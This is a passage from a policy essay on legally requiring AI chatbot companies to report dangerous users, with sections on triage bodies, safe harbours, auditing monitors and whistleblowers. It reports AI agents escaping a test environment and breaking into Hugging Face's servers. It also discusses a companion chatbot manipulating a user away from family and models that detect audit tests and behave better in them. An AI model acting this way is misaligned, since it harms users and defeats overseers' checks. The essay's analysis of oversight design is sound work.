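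The Logic (2026), a Canadian business publication, found that 77% of the subscribers it surveyed supported requiring companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them also had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. These answers show what people want companies to do about dangerous strangers, which may differ from how they would want a company to treat what they themselves write in distress.

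### Where a dangerous user could go

A user who distrusts one chatbot can switch to another in a minute, much faster than a patient can find a new therapist. DuckDuckGo offers free, anonymous access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and promises never to store the chats in a profile. If one of those companies flagged a chat, it might have no name to give the police. A user can also download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the chats.

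No one seems to have measured how many dangerous users would leave a service that reports them. People who plan carefully are the most likely to leave, and they may also be the most dangerous. Someone who types threats in a rage probably hasn't read the privacy policy and may stay. A duty to report could then send police many impulsive threats while the most serious planners moved to unmonitored models, which might also give them more help.

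The harm from dangerous users leaving or going silent depends on how much violence their conversations were preventing. In the therapy example, treatment stopped 20% of the potential killers. If a chatbot stopped only 5%, and warnings worked as before, a duty to report would still save lives unless about 70% of dangerous users left or went silent. Less protection may therefore be lost when a dangerous user stops confiding in a chatbot than when a patient stops confiding in a therapist. The loss would be greater if chatbots reliably calmed people down, but nobody knows how often they do.

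### The father whom Google reported

On a Friday night in February 2021, a stay-at-home father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and hurting. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark. He photographed the swelling with his Android phone to track it. His wife arranged a video appointment for the next morning, and a nurse told them to send photographs for the doctor to review beforehand.

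The phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where Google flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google probably used a classifier, since the pictures were new. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures, according to Newser, and Google's report led to a police investigation.

Mark learned about the investigation in December, when the San Francisco police sent him a letter and copies of their search warrants. An investigator had asked Google for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history, messages, photographs and videos. The investigator had decided that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark because his phone number and email address no longer worked.

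The police cleared Mark, but he had little remedy against Google. He appealed and sent the company the police report, but it still refused to restore his account. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* lists his emails, contacts, photographs and phone plan among his losses. Google said it stood by its decisions about Mark and a second man also cleared by police. Mark considered suing but decided it was not worth about $7,000. Federal law also protects companies from most lawsuits over such reports.

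The police cleared Mark within ten months, but Google kept his account closed permanently, which the legal duty to report did not require. Counting only wrongful arrests would miss this harm.

Mark could point to a medical appointment, but a chatbot user who wrote something violent in a bad mood may have no such record of what they meant. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied said whether it would tell a user about a referral afterwards. Al-Sibai also warns that someone could impersonate an enemy, threaten violence in a chatbot conversation and get armed police sent to that person's home.

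### The case for a legal duty

This evidence doesn't rule out that a reporting duty saves lives, because a prevented attack is almost invisible in the data. If an officer visits someone who would have killed three people, and the person gives up the plan, the file looks much like the file from a needless visit. Homicide statistics would not reveal the effect either. If a reporting duty prevented 40 homicides in a country that has 20,000 a year, the total would fall by only 0.2%, less than it often changes from one year to the next.

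This argument deserves weight, but it applies to both sides, since an attack by someone who stopped confiding because of the duty is just as hard to attribute. The argument is a reason not to conclude from weak data that reporting fails, but it can't show that reporting works.

A stronger argument for compelled reporting is that under voluntary reporting, the company sets the threshold. It has a reason to set it high, because a referral may frighten customers by revealing how closely the company reads their conversations.

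The published policies suggest that companies consider their own interests. Microsoft, for example, says it may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers, according to Cheon and colleagues. A legislature could at least set the reporting threshold in public, where voters can debate it and courts can interpret it.

A company may fail to act on its own monitor's flags if nothing requires it to. Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* describes a lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini that Jonathan Gavalas's father brought after his son's suicide in October 2025. The suit claims that Google flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. If that is true, better detection would not have helped, but a duty to act on the flags might have. When a user is at risk of suicide, acting on a flag should usually mean contacting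 a crisis service instead of the police.

Lior proposes a duty to warn, modelled on *Tarasoff*, that would apply only after a system flags a user and people review the case. One reason is that AI companies promise much less confidentiality than therapists do, so a warning breaks less of a promise. Users may not see it that way, since a third of them have told a chatbot something they kept from the people close to them. But the duty would be much narrower than a universal one, and trained reviewers would make the first judgment.

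Competition is another reason to compel reporting. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 100 million users and earn $20 a year per user. If only one refers dangerous users to the police, 1% of its customers might move to the other, costing it $20 million a year. Both companies might prefer to refer serious cases, but each has a reason to wait for the other to start. If the law requires both to report, customers can't avoid reporting by switching between them, so neither company loses customers to the other by doing it.

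A common reporting duty can do this only among the companies it covers. People could still run downloaded models at home, and a duty broad enough to frighten ordinary users would lead some of them to do the same.

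## Ways to design reporting so that it informs

A legislature that requires reporting still has to choose who reads the reports, which dangers they cover and what consequences a company faces for sending a bad report. These choices can prevent some of the failures of bank and child-abuse reporting, but most of them also create a new problem.

### Experts between the company and the police

*Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's article for a University of Minnesota law journal, proposes a tipline modelled on the one for child sexual abuse material. Companies would have to report content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and an organization of experts would decide what to pass to the police. Future of Good's *Danger was flagged, but not reported*, a Canadian opinion article, calls for an independent commission to do this sorting. Mental health professionals, police and privacy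 experts would help set its legal thresholds.

With a triage body like this, a company would no longer decide alone how dangerous a user must seem before anyone outside hears about it. The experts could also prevent some police visits to harmless users. Van Dort concedes that cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat is not clearly imminent, would remain difficult.

The body would need a large staff. If companies forwarded every flag, as Van Dort's wording suggests, the company in the earlier example would send enough to occupy more than 2,000 readers. If the company's own reviewers filtered the flags first, it would send about 2,570 reports, which 160 people could read at half an hour each. A company that can hand over every hard case also has less reason to review its flags carefully, though Van Dort sees an advantage in sparing companies the stress of borderline decisions.

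Diab notes that Canada's financial intelligence agency already does similar work, receiving banks' reports and deciding which ones to give to the police. Diab accepts that a triage body could reduce over-reporting, but the objection about scanning private conversations still applies. The experts might prevent a needless police visit, but by then a monitor, a company reviewer and an expert would all have examined what the user wrote.

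The law could let the experts look up criminal records and gun licences for more context. But one office would then hold people's private conversations as well as their police files.

### A short list of reportable dangers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because some reporting systems in other fields had such broad criteria that useful reports risked getting lost. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law expert at the University of Calgary, made a similar point about threats, saying that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to radio station 620 CKRM.

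A short list reduces over-reporting but leaves gaps. In the earlier example, a rule limited to explicit threats missed 55 of 100 reportable exchanges. A list also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of yet. The California report recommends that agencies review the reports they receive and have the power to expand the list. It also recommends mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. The sister of the woman who skipped the birthday dinner could then tell a regulator about a kind of harm not on the company's list.

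The report also suggests that developers could skip some of the mandatory reporting if they test a model enough before release and publish a summary. This would reward testing, but a test before release can't show how a chatbot affects someone over six months.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much longer list. Besides actual harm, developers would report near misses, safety test results and evidence that a model can deceive or manipulate people. A long list is easier to justify here because most of these reports would be about models, and an unnecessary report about a model wastes an official's time but doesn't send an officer to anyone's home.

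### Safe harbours, fees and caps

Kolt and colleagues point out that some companies may avoid rigorous safety testing if they must disclose the results. Arlen's argument about monitoring has the same logic. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest a safe harbour from liability, like those in environmental and financial regulation. The California report also suggests one.

If a safe harbour is too broad, a company could report that its chatbot had harmed someone and then use the report to block the victim's lawsuit. A narrower rule could stop the victim from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to sue on other evidence. For referrals, the law could protect only those that a trained person had reviewed. Otherwise a company could forward every flag, and the people it wrongly accused couldn't sue.

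A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting, so it can increase over-reporting. Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report, but nobody seems to have proposed this for AI companies. The closest proposal is a bond that Kolt and colleagues suggest for a voluntary scheme. Developers would pay in advance and get the money back gradually if they took part in good faith. This would discourage them from dropping out, but it wouldn't charge them for each weak report.

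By the earlier threshold calculation, a company that paid $10 to file a report and $1 million for each missed case would report anyone with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. A fee of $990 per report would raise that threshold to one in 1,000. But if only one missed case in ten came to light, the same fee would raise it to one in 100. A regulator that doesn't know how often missed cases come to light could easily set the fee too high. After an attack, it would also have to explain why it had charged a company for warning the police.

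A cap on reports may work better, because it makes the company rank its own cases. An agency that can read 500 reports a day could limit the company to 500, and the company would have to choose the strongest using everything its reviewers know. The agency in the earlier example could not rank cases this way, and reached only 14 of the 72 true cases it received. The law would need an exception for imminent threats, since the most serious case might arrive after the company has sent its 500 reports for the day. Companies might also fill the cap every day to look diligent.

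Kolt and colleagues would also punish inaccurate or incomplete reporting, whether negligent or deliberate. Such penalties might have deterred Amazon from filing a million false reports without the files, but they would not stop a company from sending complete and accurate reports about harmless people.

### Telling companies which reports helped

Banks rarely learn which of their reports helped anyone, and police do not have to comment on the child-abuse reports they receive. The scheme of Kolt and colleagues would reward reporting by sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. A developer could then learn about a jailbreak from a competitor's report, but not whether its own reports had been any good.

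To avoid the bias of voluntary comments, a triage body could pick 400 of a company's referrals at random and require the police to say what they found. If 100 of the 400 had been worth sending, the company's precision would be about 25%, give or take four percentage points.

Feedback from police has its own risks. If police tend to visit users with criminal records, those users' cases will more often produce a result, and a monitor trained on the results may learn to flag people like them. Police would also be telling a chatbot company about its customers' arrests or hospital stays, which they could avoid by sharing only totals for each type of report.

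### Separate channels for users and models

Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different agencies. Cybersecurity reports, for example, would go to cybersecurity specialists. The same reasoning supports separate channels for reports about dangerous users and reports about faulty models. The channel for faulty models could leave out names, as aviation's confidential reporting system does.

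One exchange can involve both a dangerous user and a faulty model. If a chatbot coached someone who was planning an attack, the company might report the user to the police and say nothing to the regulator about the coaching. A rule could require the company to state in every referral whether the model had helped the user. If it had, the company would also have to send the regulator a copy without the user's name.

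Some reporting can cover the whole system instead of individual cases. Canada's Bill C-34 would make companies publish how often they notify the police, and a stronger rule could also require them to publish the error rates of their monitors and reviewers. The public could then judge the system without reading anyone's conversations. The California report warns that critics regard some disclosure as "transparency washing", in which companies publish information and change nothing. A company could also understate its error rates, so someone else would have to check them.

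### Checking a monitor that someone else runs

An auditor can check precision by reading a few hundred of the company's reports, but checking recall means searching the exchanges that the monitor did not flag.

Suppose an auditor reads *n* unflagged exchanges, chosen at random, and finds nothing dangerous. If a share *q* of all unflagged exchanges were dangerous, the chance of this result would be

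(1 − *q*)^*n*

The chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the dangerous share is no higher than that. With a sample of 300,000, this upper bound is about one in 100,000.

The auditor would learn little from a sample that contained no misses, as the table shows. In the earlier example, only 100 of the billion exchanges each day were dangerous, or one in ten million, and the monitor caught 90 of them.

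| Exchanges read | Upper bound on dangerous share | Misses a day this allows | Recall could be as low as |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 33 million | 1 in 11 million | 90 | 50% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 90% |

A sample of 300,000 exchanges can't distinguish this good monitor from one that misses 99% of dangerous exchanges. Reading 33 million exchanges for two minutes each would take about 550 people a year. Even reading 300 million probably wouldn't confirm that recall was 90%, because the sample would include about three of the ten misses on average and would rarely include none of them.

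The auditor can get a better estimate by reading more of the unflagged exchanges that the monitor scored as most suspicious. Suppose a million unflagged exchanges a day score just below the threshold, and eight of the ten misses are among them. The auditor reads 200,000 of these and 100,000 of the others. Each miss found in the high-scoring group then stands for five, because the auditor read a fifth of the group. If the auditor finds two, the estimate for that group is ten. If the auditor finds none, the group probably contains no more than about 15. This bound is far more useful than one of 10,000, and it requires reading the same number of exchanges.

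The weakness is that the auditor's sample depends on the monitor's own scores. If the monitor can't detect threats in a certain language, it will give them low scores and leave them among the other billion exchanges. The auditor reads only one in 10,000 of those, so would probably find none of the threats. Choosing the sample with a different monitor's scores would help, unless both monitors missed the same threats. Any sampling also lets strangers read private conversations, nearly all of them harmless, so the auditor should not see users' names.

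Planted test cases let an auditor measure recall even though real dangerous conversations are rare. The auditor writes 200 dangerous conversations, conducts them through ordinary-looking accounts and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180, its recall on these cases is 90%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. If reviewers then report only 120 of the 180, the regulator learns that the company fails to report a third of the dangerous conversations it detects.

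The auditor can also plant harmless conversations that look dangerous, such as a novelist's questions about poison, to see whether reviewers clear them. The triage body would need a secret list of the planted accounts so that it never sent the police to investigate one.

But planted cases measure recall only for dangers that the auditor thought of and could imitate, and a real attacker may write differently. A company might also learn to recognize the test accounts, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, and treat them more carefully. So auditors would have to keep changing the accounts and use some with months of ordinary history.

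### Employees who break the silence

An audit can show that a company dropped real cases, but not that a manager told the reviewers to drop them. A regulator usually needs someone inside the company to establish that.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they exposed. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and about half suffered career damage.

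These whistleblowers were successful and mostly famous, so the study can't show how many people stayed silent or how often a typical whistleblower suffers. Only 13% sought anonymity, for instance, but anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The cases are still good evidence that insiders can reveal what outsiders can't see, and that they often suffer for it.

Beri and Baker recommend protection from retaliation, anonymous reporting, advice for people unsure whether a rule has been broken, and a share of any fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers a share of 10% to 30%. At those rates, a $1 million fine under one of the new state AI laws would bring an employee at most $300,000, which may not make up for losing a career at a leading AI company. Beri and Baker suggest a larger share unless the fines are high enough.

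Rewards also attract weak tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and made awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, which works out to about 500 to 800 each. A whistleblower office can therefore have the same caseload problem as a police force that receives flags.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, which shows how uncertain an employee's position can be. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. It let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. Two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety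 cases.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while carrying it out. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They say that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident. They also say that the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak.

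According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but not in writing and without details. Balesni says the company told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property.

OpenAI disputes this. It called the firings a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would still bring in outside evaluators. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over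 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, and a researcher and an executive could disagree about whether the same conduct was openness or a leak. An employee who reads about the case may decide that it is safer to tell auditors less. The researchers asked OpenAI for written rules on what staff may share and with whom, which would reduce this fear.

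California's law protects certain employees who warn the Attorney General of a catastrophic danger, but it may not cover conversations with a private evaluator. The California report suggests considering protection for good-faith warnings about conduct that is risky but legal. If a regulator relies on outside auditors, the law should also protect employees who answer the auditors' questions.

### A user who may be violent

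For the user who asked when the office car park empties, the best design would have the company's reviewers read the whole conversation and report it only if it contained a threat or signs of a plan against someone identifiable. They would send imminent threats straight to the police and other reports to a triage body, which could check police records and gun licences before deciding whether anyone should visit. The safe harbour would cover only reviewed reports, and after a fixed period the triage body would delete those it did not pursue.

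The company would probably not report this user on the evidence of that one evening. A rule broad enough to catch this conversation would also catch many harmless people who are angry with their bosses. The company could flag the account for another look if the user returned to the subject, which would give reviewers more evidence without involving the police.

### A model that manipulates its users

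The case of the companion chatbot that discouraged a woman from going to her sister's birthday dinner needs a different reporting design. Nobody has to know her name, and there is little reason to involve the police. The company would report to a safety regulator how often its monitor flags such replies for each version of the model, along with the monitor's error rates. A company that found and fixed the problem would face a lower penalty than one that hid it.

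Planted tests are much more powerful here because an auditor can repeat the situation, whereas no one can rerun the car park conversation to see what that person would do. The auditor can tell the chatbot about a sister's birthday a thousand times, in different words and after weeks of friendly conversation. Suppose that in 1,000 tests of each version, the old one discourages the user from going 20 times and the new one 60 times. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the regulator can ask the company what it changed.

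The auditor would learn this without reading any user's conversations. But the model might detect the tests and behave better in them, so the auditor should also examine a sample of real conversations with the names removed. Complaints from relatives and warnings from engineers could help the auditor decide what to test next.
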